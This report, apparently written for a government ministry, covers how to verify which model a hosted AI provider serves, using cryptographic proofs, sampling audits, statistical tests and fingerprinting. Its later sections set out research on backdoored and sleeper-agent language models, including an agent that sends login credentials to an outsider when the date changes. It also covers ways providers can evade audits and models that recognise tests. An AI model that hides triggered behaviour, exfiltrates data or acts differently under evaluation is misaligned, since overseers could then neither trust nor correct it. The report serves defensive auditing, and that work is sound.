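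| zkLLM | Llama 2 13B | One inference | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | about 200 KB | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | One token by default | 221–226 s for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B | A whole reply | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens (Qwen2.5-32B) | 134.8 MiB | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B in full | Random parts of a reply | 450 s | 8 MiB | Intended |
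| Anchuri and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Random paths | Milliseconds | Moderately larger than full proofs | No |

### What it would cost the ministry

If the ministry handled 100,000 requests a day, each 1,024 tokens long, on a model like Maverick, FlashProve would have to prove 102.4 million tokens a day. At 111 tokens a second, that would take about 922,500 GPU-seconds, or just under 11 H100s running around the clock. The proofs would come to about 1.9 terabytes a day, or nearly 700 terabytes a year if the ministry had to keep them all. Checking them would occupy about 25 processor cores.

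Money is not the main obstacle at this scale. Solberg quotes a rental price of $2.50 an hour for the RTX PRO 6000. If an H100 cost the same, the ministry would pay about $640 a day, or about two thirds of a cent per letter. Covering what the default proof leaves out would cost more. To cover every token of 300-token replies, the ministry would need 300 default proofs per reply, and thus more than 3,000 GPUs, unless it accepted the looser setting that checks a whole reply at once.

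Sable's proofs cover whole replies from the start, but they take longer. Proving four 4,096-token requests together takes 253 seconds on Qwen2.5-32B, so proving 100,000 such requests would need about 73 GPUs running for a day and cost about $4,400. Grouping requests reveals parts of each one to whoever checks the proof. That doesn't matter for a ministry checking its own letters, but a provider could not group requests from different customers.

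### Proving a random sample

The ministry may not need a proof for every letter. Gong and colleagues note that a provider can produce a proof long after answering, by rerunning the computation for a request selected for audit. The ministry could keep all its letters and replies, pick some at random each evening, and demand proofs for those.

If the provider has substituted another model for a fraction f of the replies, and the ministry checks n of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^n. This assumes that a substituted reply always fails its check. For 100,000 letters a day and FlashProve's speed, the numbers come out as follows:

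| Proofs per day | Time on one H100 | Chance of catching 1,000 substituted letters | 100 substituted letters | One substituted letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 minutes | 63% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 300 | 46 minutes | 95% | 26% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 2.6 hours | over 99.9% | 63% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 7.7 hours | over 99.9% | 95% | 3% |

One GPU working less than an hour a day would therefore be enough to expose a provider that sends 1% of the letters to a cheaper model. A ministry that checks only 100 letters a day would have a 95% chance within a month of catching a provider that uses a cheaper model for one letter in a thousand.

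Sampling gives much less protection against someone who wants to alter one particular letter. A government that fears political interference has to worry about that case, and only a proof for every letter would cover it.

The ministry must choose which letters to check after it has received the replies. Anchuri and colleagues describe "fairwashing", in which a provider uses a fair model while under audit and a biased one for its real users. Similarly, a provider that knew in advance which letters would be checked could use the expensive model only for those. The ministry also has to count a missing proof as a failure, or the provider could claim a technical fault whenever the sample included a letter it had answered with a different model.

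With FlashProve's default setting, a substituted reply can pass, because a smaller model will often produce the same next token as the approved one. If it did so seven times in ten, the ministry would need about 1,000 proofs for a 95% chance of catching substitution in 1% of replies, instead of the 300 needed if substituted replies always failed.

A reply from the right model can also fail a check. According to Solberg, FlashProve's integer version of Maverick and the ordinary 16-bit model chose different tokens at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. If the provider served the ordinary model, 1,000 checks could produce 70 to 90 false failures, and the ten real substitutions would be hard to find among them. The ministry's letters may be more predictable than those texts, and so cause fewer false failures, but it would be safer for the provider to serve the integer version.

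### System prompts, tools and filters

The schemes differ in how they treat text that the provider adds. In Sable, the customer has to receive the entire input, including any system prompt from the provider. If the provider hides part of it, the proof doesn't match the input the customer has, and the check fails. The ministry would therefore know exactly which instructions the model received, but a provider that regards its system prompt as a trade secret would not agree to this.

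FlashProve-Next lets the provider keep its prompt secret. The commitment covers the hidden prompt as well as the weights, and each proof includes the claim that the model used that prompt. The ministry could not read the prompt but would notice if it changed, because the commitment would change too.

FlashProve-Next also covers tool calls, in which the model queries another program, such as a database of housing regulations. The proof can include the text the database returned, but it cannot show whether that text was true.

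Song explicitly excludes separate models, such as external classifiers. A safety filter is usually such a model, so the provider or host would have to commit to the filter and prove its decisions separately. Otherwise, the ministry could have a valid proof for the reply and still not know whether the approved filter had screened it.

A filter can also interfere with the proof for the main model. If it cuts a reply off partway, Sable rejects the text, because the model neither reached its length limit nor ended the reply itself. The ministry would learn that something had interrupted the reply, but not what. A reply that combines text from two models, as in Anthropic's fallback, would not match a commitment to only one of them.

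### A valid proof for a hollow model

A proof can be valid even when the model behind it is much smaller than the provider advertises. Gong and colleagues demonstrate this with what they call a Hollow-LLM. The provider announces a large architecture but fills it with weights that make most of it do almost no work. It commits to the full set of weights but answers requests using only the small model inside. The proof is valid because the reply follows from the committed weights. Gong and colleagues developed two ways to build such weights without training, and found that the hollow version answers exactly as well as the small model inside it while greatly reducing the cost of serving.

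Gong and colleagues stress that this is not a flaw in the cryptography. The proof establishes only that the equations hold, and the mistake is to read more into it. They cite two prominent cryptocurrency companies whose glossaries make this mistake by describing such proofs as confirming a model's size.

The result holds when the weights are secret, the architecture is public, and nothing ties the commitment to a known reference model. If the weights are public, the trick fails because anyone can inspect the model and compare commitments. Behavioural tests might also expose a provider that exaggerates too much, but Gong and colleagues did not evaluate such tests.

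Hollow weights are less of a threat if the ministry's staff tested the hollow model and were satisfied with its letters, because a valid proof then means that they are still getting the model they tested. The ministry may be paying too much for it, and a contract or law that sets requirements by model size would be easy to evade. The threat is more serious if the provider lets the ministry test the large model and then commits to the hollow one.

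### Tying the commitment to the approved version

A proof ties a reply to a commitment, but someone still has to check that the commitment is for the version the ministry approved. If the weights are public, the ministry can download the model, run the published conversion program and compute Sable's commitment itself. Solberg adds that the ministry needs a second hash for all the constants outside the weights, such as rounding rules and lookup tables, and that neither value should come from the company running the server, which could otherwise choose tables that suit it.

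If the weights are secret, the ministry cannot compute the commitment itself and must get it from the provider. Its best option is to link the commitment to the model during testing. Before the launch, it could require the provider to publish the commitment and attach a proof under it to every answer in the acceptance test. At FlashProve's speed, 2,000 test questions would take about five hours on one GPU. If the ministry then accepted only proofs under the same commitment, it would be using the weights its staff tested, whatever the provider calls them. Outside evaluators could do the same, which would help because, as Pogorelec points out, they currently cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the provider serves.

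The provider may also have to replace the commitment even if it never changes the model. FlashProve's commitment hides the weights for only about 16 million requests, after which the provider has to spend another 39 minutes creating a new one. At 100,000 proofs a day, the ministry would use up a commitment in about 160 days. A commitment shared among all the provider's customers would run out sooner. A new commitment to the same weights would presumably have a different value, because it would use fresh random data to hide them. The ministry would then need evidence that the old and new commitments contain the same weights, or it would have to repeat its tests.

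## What tests of the answers alone can detect

If the provider offers neither attestation nor proofs, the ministry can still send prompts and study the replies, usually by comparing them with replies from a reference copy, a trusted copy of the promised model. The ministry can download a reference copy if the model's weights are public, but it normally has none for a closed model.

### Comparing two sets of answers

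Because of random sampling, even an honest host gives different answers to the same letter, so the ministry has to compare distributions of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, state the problem as a test between two samples. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference copy gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the probability that the hosted model does. The hypothesis of an honest service is

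P(y | x) = Q(y | x), for the prompts x that the ministry cares about

The ministry collects answers from both models under the same sampling settings and rejects the hypothesis that the models are the same if the answers differ by more than chance would explain.

To measure the difference, Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a score k for how similar two answers are, and they count the positions at which both answers have the same token. Then

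MMD = average k between two reference answers + average k between two hosted answers − 2 × average k between one of each

Suppose a citizen asks whether she may appeal, and the model replies in one word. The reference copy answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while the hosted model gives each answer half the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and two hosted answers match with probability 0.5. A reference answer and a hosted answer also match with probability 0.5. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If the hosted model also answered "yes" 80% of the time, all three probabilities would be 0.68 and the MMD would be zero.

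With a limited number of answers, the estimated MMD will rarely be exactly zero, even for an honest host. The ministry therefore pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups many times, and recalculates the MMD each time. If very few random splits produce a value as large as the original one, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

This version of the MMD compares answers one position at a time, so it can miss differences in how words are combined. Suppose the reference copy answers "approve today" or "reject tomorrow" with equal probability, and the hosted model answers "approve tomorrow" or "reject today" with equal probability. The MMD is zero, although the two models never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues accept this weakness because measures without it tend to need many more answers. For example, a test that counts only identical answers may find no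 matches in a small sample of long answers.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test caught a typical compressed or watermarked version of an open model 77.4% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%. It also detected retraining on a different kind of text from the kind it checked. When Llama-3 8B was retrained on examples of computer code and tested on continuations of Wikipedia articles, the test detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through the examples. This should reassure a ministry that worries about retraining on one political topic, because the effects may also show up in unrelated text such as its housing letters.

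A provider can weaken the test by substituting another model only some of the time. The MMD is a squared distance, so if a fraction f of the replies comes from another model, it falls to f² of its full value, or 4% at 20% substitution. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from an 8-bit copy and the rest from the original, the test raised an alarm about as often as it would for an honest host. On smaller models, it raised an alarm little more often than that even when every answer came from the 8-bit copy. The 77.4% figure is an average over models of several sizes, so it may hide the weaker results on small models.

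The ministry could compensate by collecting roughly 25 times as many answers, which it could afford, since Gao and colleagues paid less than a dollar per audit. But a more sensitive test also picks up more harmless differences. Cai and colleagues point out that the MMD between two instances of the same model can be quite large even when a reputable company hosts one of them, because hosts run different software. With enough answers, the ministry might reject nearly every host, including honest ones.

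### Why cheaper checks miss compression

Cai and colleagues also tried simpler methods, mainly against a provider that serves a compressed copy to save money.

Their first method was a text classifier, a program that learns to recognise a model by its style. They trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of four open models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters. The classifiers distinguished the originals from 8-bit copies with 48.7% to 51.65% accuracy, no better than chance. Earlier classifiers of the same type had reached about 98% between unrelated models and about 80% between larger and smaller models of one series.

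Another method is to ask the model what it is. The models tested usually gave a family name and a developer, but fewer than 5% of direct questions about size or compression got a reliable answer. A provider can add an instruction such as "You are LLaMA", which made models other than LLaMA much less likely to identify themselves correctly.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, did not distinguish the versions well either. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the original and an 8-bit copy.

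| Model | General knowledge (MMLU), original | MMLU, 8-bit | School mathematics (GSM8K), original | GSM8K, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 62.8 | 62.3 | 65.4 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3 70B | 78.2 | 77.8 | 88.4 | 87.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.9 | 71.9 | 81.8 | 79.5 |
| Qwen2 72B | 82.2 | 82.0 | 86.8 | 86.9 |

The larger gaps in mathematics are hard to interpret because the original Llama-3 8B's score varied by nearly five points between runs. A provider that does not disclose its temperature setting can also blame a low score on the temperature. Since the questions are public, the provider can recognise them and send them to the genuine model. The MMD test is harder to evade this way because the ministry can use its own letters as prompts.

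A ministry that only wants good letters may not mind a copy that scores within a point of the original. But the copy is not the version the ministry's staff approved, and nobody has checked whether it treats unusual cases the same way.

### Token probabilities

A test can be much more sensitive if the API returns the model's probabilities for the next token as well as the token it chose. Each answer then contains several precise numbers that depend on the weights. These numbers vary slightly even between identical requests to the same model, so the test can't require an exact match.

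Chauvin and colleagues, whose hourly one-letter prompts turned up the 37 suspected changes described earlier, deal with this by averaging. They send the prompt "x" several times to each of two services, or to the same service at two different times, and ask for one token. For each candidate token i, they average the logarithm of its probability in each set of answers, giving a₁(i) and a₂(i). The test statistic is

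S = average over all tokens i of |a₁(i) − a₂(i)|

They again use random reshuffling to decide whether S is too large to be chance.

One paper compared methods on 290 altered versions of five small open models, made by retraining them, deleting some of the weights or adding noise. It scored each method by how well it ranked altered models above unaltered ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper's own method scored 0.915, a set of algebra questions 0.878, and the MMD test 0.670. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with the paper's method, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the MMD test. The paper's method could detect a single step of retraining, but every method had more trouble detecting LoRA, a popular lightweight form of retraining that changes the weights much less.

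Few services return these probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues got them from 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many model hosts. An endpoint is one model as served by one host. Four of the eleven providers in Cai and colleagues' March 2025 survey, including Anthropic, returned none. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers reached them through OpenRouter, but not through its own API. This makes a one-token test through OpenRouter more expensive.

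*Ventor-QTest* avoids part of this problem because it needs probabilities only from the reference copy. That helps with open models on uncooperative hosts, but not with closed models.

### Audits of services in use

Gao and colleagues ran the first large audit of this kind in the summer of 2024. They tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served four of Meta's Llama models, and compared the answers with those from the weights Meta had published. Eleven endpoints gave a different distribution of answers. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and its version of Llama-3 8B gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. The test could not show why the answers differed. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that would affect the answers. Liang, one of the researchers, is a co-founder of Together AI,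 which was among the nine companies and whose endpoints all passed. The researchers say they did not share the work with any of the companies before publication.

Resellers have a worse record. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", which sell access to well-known models in places where the official service is expensive or unavailable. It identified 17 such services, used in 187 research papers, and audited three of them. Its main tool, LLMmap, sends chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Of 24 endpoints, 11 resembled a different model from the one advertised. One seller's GPT-4o-mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

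Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also checked their tools on six endpoints they had set up themselves, three of them dishonest. LLMmap accepted a substitute model 5% of the time and flagged an honest endpoint 3% of the time. The MMD test accepted a substitute 18.7% of the time. Six endpoints is a small sample, and a provider that cheated more carefully might evade both tools more often.

A reseller's model can match the expected fingerprint and still perform worse than the official version. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but the model scored about 37% through the resellers on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 83.8% through Google's own API. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues could not establish why. A ministry that chose one of these resellers based on the fingerprint alone would have received a much worse service.

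A government would normally buy from the provider or an established host, so the October 2026 audit in *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) is more relevant. Parikh asked 94 models one-word questions such as "Name a smell" and counted the answers. Most models give the same answer to most questions, but a model that answers "petrichor" where the others answer "lavender" tends to do so again when asked again. The method scores each known model by how likely it is to give the answers received, then picks the one with the highest score. With forty answers, it picked the right model out of the 94 in 92.5% of cases.

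Parikh then tested 96 OpenRouter endpoints that offered 13 open models, using 36,918 calls that cost $7.20 in total. Ninety-two endpoints matched the model they claimed to serve. One of the other four, sold as Llama 4 Maverick, was serving Google's Gemma 4. Its answers matched Gemma's, it sometimes named itself Gemma, and OpenRouter billed exactly the number of tokens that Gemma would have used for the same messages. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. Within a week the endpoint disappeared from OpenRouter. On the day of the audit, four out of ten calls that let OpenRouter choose the host for Maverick apparently went to this endpoint.

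In another mismatch, the model sold as Kimi K2.5 was probably the right one with its reasoning mode turned off. The remaining two mismatches are unresolved. In one of them, a model sold through Mistral's own API as Mistral Small 3.2 looked more like a later Mistral release in two of three runs. Mistral may have been serving the newer model under the older name, or a short text that it adds to every request may have changed the answers.

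These three audits do not show that the market became more honest between 2024 and 2026, because Gao and colleagues counted any difference from the published weights, including compression, whereas Parikh asked which known model was closest. Parikh also compared each endpoint with other hosts of the same model. This second test flagged 22 of the 96 endpoints, 18 of which still matched the claimed model.

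Public monitoring could save the ministry some of this work. *Token Arena* (2026) scores how closely each endpoint's token probabilities match those of the model developer's own service on 1,024 prompts. It labels endpoints "faithful", "drifted" or "quantized or modified", and does not penalise a host that discloses compression in the product's name. If the developer offers no service, it uses the best available full-precision endpoint as the reference and gives the result a lower status.

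### Rerunning the computation

If the provider shares a little information about each reply, the ministry can repeat the computation on a reference copy of the model and compare the results. Unlike a cryptographic proof, this method requires someone other than the provider to have the weights.

In TOPLOC, a 2025 scheme, the provider creates a compact fingerprint of the computation. According to Chauvin and colleagues, it uses locality-sensitive hashing, which, unlike an ordinary hash, gives similar values for similar inputs, so small rounding differences do not cause a false alarm. *DiFR*, the source of the audit of five Llama hosts described earlier, can work from the returned text, or from a compressed record of the model's internal values if the provider supplies one. In Verde, another 2025 scheme, several providers run the same job. If their results differ, a referee narrows the dispute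 to a single operation and repeats only that. Verde needs at least one honest provider, and every provider must have the model.

Schemes that tolerate small differences also leave room to hide something within the tolerance. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, asks whether a rerun could match exactly. The intended use is an arms-control style agreement between rival states, where the party under inspection would exploit any gap. Engineers often treat the tiny rounding differences between runs as random noise, but Cankaya found that on NVIDIA GPUs they are almost never random. Repeated runs agreed to the last bit when five things stayed the same:

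1. the GPU model
2. the exact weights, in the number format actually served
3. the way the provider splits the model across GPUs
4. the versions of all the software
5. the number of requests in the batch at each step

A provider would usually know the first four already, and the fifth is one extra number per step. The exceptions, including Kimi-K2-Thinking, were a few compressed models whose software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. If the service samples tokens at random, the ministry would also need the random seed.

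The inspector does not need the same GPUs as the provider. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced the arithmetic of four types of NVIDIA GPU bit for bit on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The program does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, the design most leading models use. Cankaya's figures suggest that about 30 server processors could recheck 3,200 requests a day for a model with 100 billion active parameters, which would give a 96% chance of catching a provider that misreports one request in a thousand.

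For the ministry, this would be strong evidence of the weights and much of the configuration. The rounding errors would reveal an undisclosed change of hardware or software, and a rerun cannot match unless the provider hands over the complete input, including any system prompt of its own. As with sampled proofs, the ministry should choose which requests to check only afterwards. The provider can commit to its records with a hash of one late internal value per request. But the method requires the exact weights, so it cannot be used on closed models unless the provider lets a mutually trusted inspector hold a copy.

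*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that doesn't require rerunning each request. It assumes the customer already uses encrypted computation that hides its text from the host. The customer inserts three extra tokens at random places in the prompt, and a trusted party calculates in advance what the model should output for them. The host can't tell which tokens are the test, so it can't treat them differently. Honest runs differed from the stored values by at most about 11 on the paper's measure, while a single step of retraining produced a difference of at least 471. The method requires public weights, was tested on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and depends on encrypted computation, which is very slow.

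### Closed models without a reference copy

A ministry that uses a closed model directly from its maker cannot use most of these tests, because it has no trusted reference for comparison. *AgentProv* (2026), which compares a model's tool choices instead of its text, states that its test does not apply without such a reference.

The ministry can, however, compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. Gao and colleagues note that the reference sample can come from the same API at an earlier date, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) defines its task as deciding whether the model's parameters are still the same as they were at the start. The ministry would store a few thousand answers during its acceptance tests and repeat the same prompts every week.

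A match would suggest that the ministry still has the system its staff approved, but it wouldn't confirm the system's name, and neither would an unchanged commitment. An alarm wouldn't show what had changed.

The choice of test determines which changes a government can detect. *KBF* (2026) fingerprints a model by the limits of its knowledge, and it retested services against their earlier baselines between March and September 2026. Its main test did not reject any of the five hosts of GLM-4.7, an open model, although some served compressed versions. A more sensitive test on the same answers separated three of them. The main test would suit a ministry that only wants to know whether the provider is running a different model, but it could miss a compressed copy.

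The ministry can also check whether it is getting the same model as everyone else. Parikh's 94 profiles were built from ordinary requests through OpenRouter and include closed models such as GPT-6 Astra and several versions of Claude. If the ministry's endpoint matched the model's profile, that would be evidence that the provider was not treating the ministry differently, at least on harmless one-word questions. The favourite answers of 14 models stayed the same on 89% of questions over periods of weeks to three months, so a profile does not go out of date quickly. A provider that recognised the questions could still send them to the genuine model, and some models behave differently when they appear to be under test.

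An auditor can do better with the provider's help. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme called SumMark, which uses the short reasoning summaries that some hosted models return with their answers. Before launch, a trusted auditor assigns each model a secret set of words, about 30% of its vocabulary, and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words slightly more often in its summaries. To check a reply, the auditor counts the secret words in its summary and compares the count with what is normal for that model. The auditor needs access to the model only during setup.

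With the auditor's threshold set for 1% false alarms, SumMark caught 97.5% to 100% of substitutions on average, depending on the subject. The tests used small open models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters in the main experiments. Translating the summaries into another language and back cut detection to 79% on average and 57% in the worst case. An imitator that had learned from published summaries fooled the test up to 63% of the time.

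SumMark also certifies only the summary. A provider could have the approved model write the summary and a cheaper one write the letter to the citizen. Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and say that assurance about the answer requires either some further link between the summary and the answer, or attestation.

### Detecting a system prompt or a changed filter

Hidden instructions make identity tests less accurate. When Parikh added the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." to 14 models, correct identification fell by 6 to 9 percentage points, and with a made-up persona it fell by 9 to 16. According to Parikh, *AgentProv* found that the MMD test rejected genuine models 67% of the time when a prompt was added. A ministry that compared its service with a reference copy without the added prompt could therefore accuse a provider of substituting another model when the provider had only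 added instructions.

Some methods are designed to identify the system prompt as well as the model. FLIPS, a 2026 method that Parikh describes, uses models' attempts to write random-looking strings of zeros and ones, and treats each combination of model and system prompt as a separate target. It identified the correct combination out of 237 known ones 96% of the time. A test like this could support a claim that an approved prompt is in use, provided someone had recorded that combination beforehand. The result would be the nearest match among the recorded combinations, so it could not rule out an extra sentence in the prompt that none of them contained.

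The bill may also show that a provider is adding text the ministry didn't write, because providers charge for input by the token. Parikh sent "What is today's date?" to several models through OpenRouter. The bill was for 12 input tokens with GPT-4o and 1,247 with Grok 4.7. The number of extra tokens with Grok was the same for every message, and most of them came from a stored copy, so the added text is evidently fixed. The count doesn't show what the text contains, or whether the model's developer or OpenRouter added it.

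Hidden text may be present even when the bill is normal. Four OpenAI models and one from another company gave the correct date, which must have come from outside the model, but their bills showed only 11 or 12 tokens. The test also works only if the provider under suspicion bills honestly.

A changed filter is harder to identify. Questions about smells and poets, or the single letter "x", will almost never trigger a filter, so those tests could run for years without detecting a new one. Tests with harmful requests do reach the filter, but the results then depend on both the filter and the model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues sent the same harmful requests, disguised by a known trick, to Gemini 2.5 Flash through Google and through the three resellers. On a scale from 0 to 1, Google's service scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resellers about 0.67. An extra filter could explain the difference,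 but so could a different model or different settings.

If the provider labels its refusals, as Anthropic does, the ministry can count how often the filter acts and notice a jump. Without labels, it could compare changes in the answers to ordinary and sensitive letters. Retraining tends to affect answers on unrelated subjects, so a change confined to sensitive letters would point to the filter rather than new weights. However, a router that sends only those letters to a more cautious model could produce the same pattern.

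## Why identifying the model does not settle how it will behave

Suppose the ministry could confirm that the approved weights, system prompt and filter had produced Tuesday's letter about housing benefit. It would then know that it was still using the system its staff had tested, but everything it knew about how that system behaves would still come from those tests.

As with sampled proofs, a ministry that tests 3,000 randomly chosen letters and finds no bad reply can be fairly confident that fewer than one reply in a thousand will be bad. At 100,000 letters a day, that still allows up to 100 bad replies.

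The calculation assumes that the system stays the same and that future letters resemble the tested ones. Identifying the system helps only with the first assumption. Testing can also miss rare faults. If one letter in a million triggers a fault, 3,000 tests have a 0.3% chance of including such a letter, yet the ministry would receive one about every ten days. Someone who deliberately hides a behaviour can make it much rarer than one in a million.

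### Backdoors that tests cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone who knows a secret change a model's output. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask whether a customer can always find one by looking hard enough. They imagine a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval program. The program does well on every test the bank runs, but the company then sells applicants advice on which digits of their application to change to get approved.

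In their definition, an honest training procedure returns a classifier h, a program that sorts inputs into two classes, +1 and −1. A dishonest procedure returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the company can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no algorithm that runs in realistic time can distinguish h̃ from h. In the black-box version, the algorithm can only send inputs and read outputs, which is the ministry's position with a hosted model. In the white-box version, it also gets the complete network, including its weights.

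Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that cannot be detected by querying the model. The trainer adds a small circuit that reads part of each input as a digital signature and, if the signature is valid, overrides the normal output. Nobody without the signing key can produce a valid signature, so testing will not trigger the circuit. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), which nearly all modern cryptography also requires. Someone with the weights might notice the extra circuit, since the construction does not hide it, but still could not find an input that activates it.

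Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights is much harder, and the published methods work only for special kinds of model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the original result.

| Work | Models it covers | What it assumes |
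|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Networks with one hidden layer, built on random features | A lattice problem, or in a second version a statistical one, is hard to solve |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any neural network that its maker obfuscates before release; language models too, with a further tool for hiding messages in text | One-way functions and a very strong form of program obfuscation exist |
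| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a random first layer that training never changes, and limits on how later layers stretch or shrink distances | Lattice problems are hard to solve |

In Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box attack, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers used to set up the network. A proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data would therefore not rule out the backdoor unless the customer also supplied or checked the randomness. However, the attack leaves the hidden layer at its random starting weights, whereas developers normally train the whole network. Whether such a backdoor would survive that training was an open question when the attack was published. Anyone who sees one input before and after it is altered to trigger the backdoor can also recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

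Bogdanov and colleagues make a sharper criticism of the lattice-based version, that someone without the key can find stronger manipulations than the key provides. Their own backdoor gives its owner an exponentially large advantage, and no checker can reliably detect it, even with unlimited computing power. But it has a different effect, which is to make two very different inputs produce nearly the same output.

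Only the proof by Kalavasis and colleagues covers language models, and they call their constructions purely theoretical. It requires honest developers to routinely obfuscate their models, which means rewriting them so that they work as before but nobody can understand them. Bogdanov and colleagues consider obfuscation far from practical. No published proof therefore covers an ordinary large language model whose weights the customer can inspect. A ministry that sees only the model's answers has black-box access, which is weaker than access to the weights.

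Inspecting the weights can also help more than the theory above suggests. Most experimental backdoors come from poisoned training data, in which an attacker has altered some examples to teach a hidden behaviour. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that backdoors taught through the labels of such data can't have the asymmetry of a digital signature. If a model can learn to recognise the trigger from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can train a model to recognise it too.

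Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was learnable, the attacker's models applied it to new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule was as hard to learn as a cryptographic function, both sides were about 50% accurate, no better than chance.

The defender needs the weights and a good sample of inputs that do and do not set off the backdoor, and a ministry using a closed model has neither. The result also doesn't limit a provider that writes a hidden rule straight into the weights. Kaneko cites 2024 work in which Draguns and colleagues did this in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

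### Hidden behaviour in trained language models

Ordinary training can hide a behaviour from ordinary tests, without cryptography. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models they called sleeper agents. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) reports that these models behaved helpfully during evaluation but harmfully when the system prompt contained a cue as innocuous as the current year. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour survived standard safety training methods. Adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it not to, sometimes taught the sleeper agents to recognise their trigger more precisely and so hide the behaviour better.

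A date is an awkward trigger for the ministry because every letter written after that date would activate it. *SilentCall* (2026) applied the idea to an agent, a model that can call other programs. The agent did its normal work when the system date was before 2026, but when the date was in 2026, it also sent login credentials to an outsider. The weights were the same before and after New Year, so any identity check would have passed. The ministry can run its acceptance tests with the date set years ahead, but it cannot guess every other possible trigger.

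Reading the training data may not help either. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) worked with open models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained one on lists of numbers written by a copy of the same model that had instructions to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and the trained model never answered in German. When the researchers added ordinary number lists to the training data, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned one particular name and to none of the others. They think the contrast with the ordinary examples lets the model connect the behaviour with the name instead of with the task.

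The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. In one experiment, the share of misaligned answers rose from about 7% to 16% under one system prompt but hardly changed under a normal assistant prompt. Clarke and colleagues conclude that checking each training dataset separately can miss a danger that appears only when a developer combines them. If the provider let an auditor read one suspicious dataset, the auditor could test it in isolation and reasonably but wrongly clear it.

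An auditor with the weights can search the model for hidden behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of this on a 7-billion-parameter reconstruction of a sleeper agent. The search ranked phrases about deployment first, which matched the subject of the real trigger, but none of the phrases it found set off the behaviour. Such a result would usefully warn an auditor who had no other reason for suspicion, but it would not prove that the model had a backdoor.

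In all of these experiments, researchers planted the behaviour themselves or reused a model in which someone else had planted it. The experiments show that a provider could do the same, but they are not evidence that any commercial provider has.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently when tested even if nobody planned it. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by giving 12 models records of 413 test conversations and 333 real ones and asking which were tests. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked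 inside six models and found that all of them represent tests and real use differently.

These studies measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it then behaves differently. The evidence on that is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between the two settings. It also cites work in which a model's remarks about being tested had little effect on what it did. However, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite several studies that changed the internal signals linked to test recognition and found that safety-related behaviour changed too. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of test awareness was measured.

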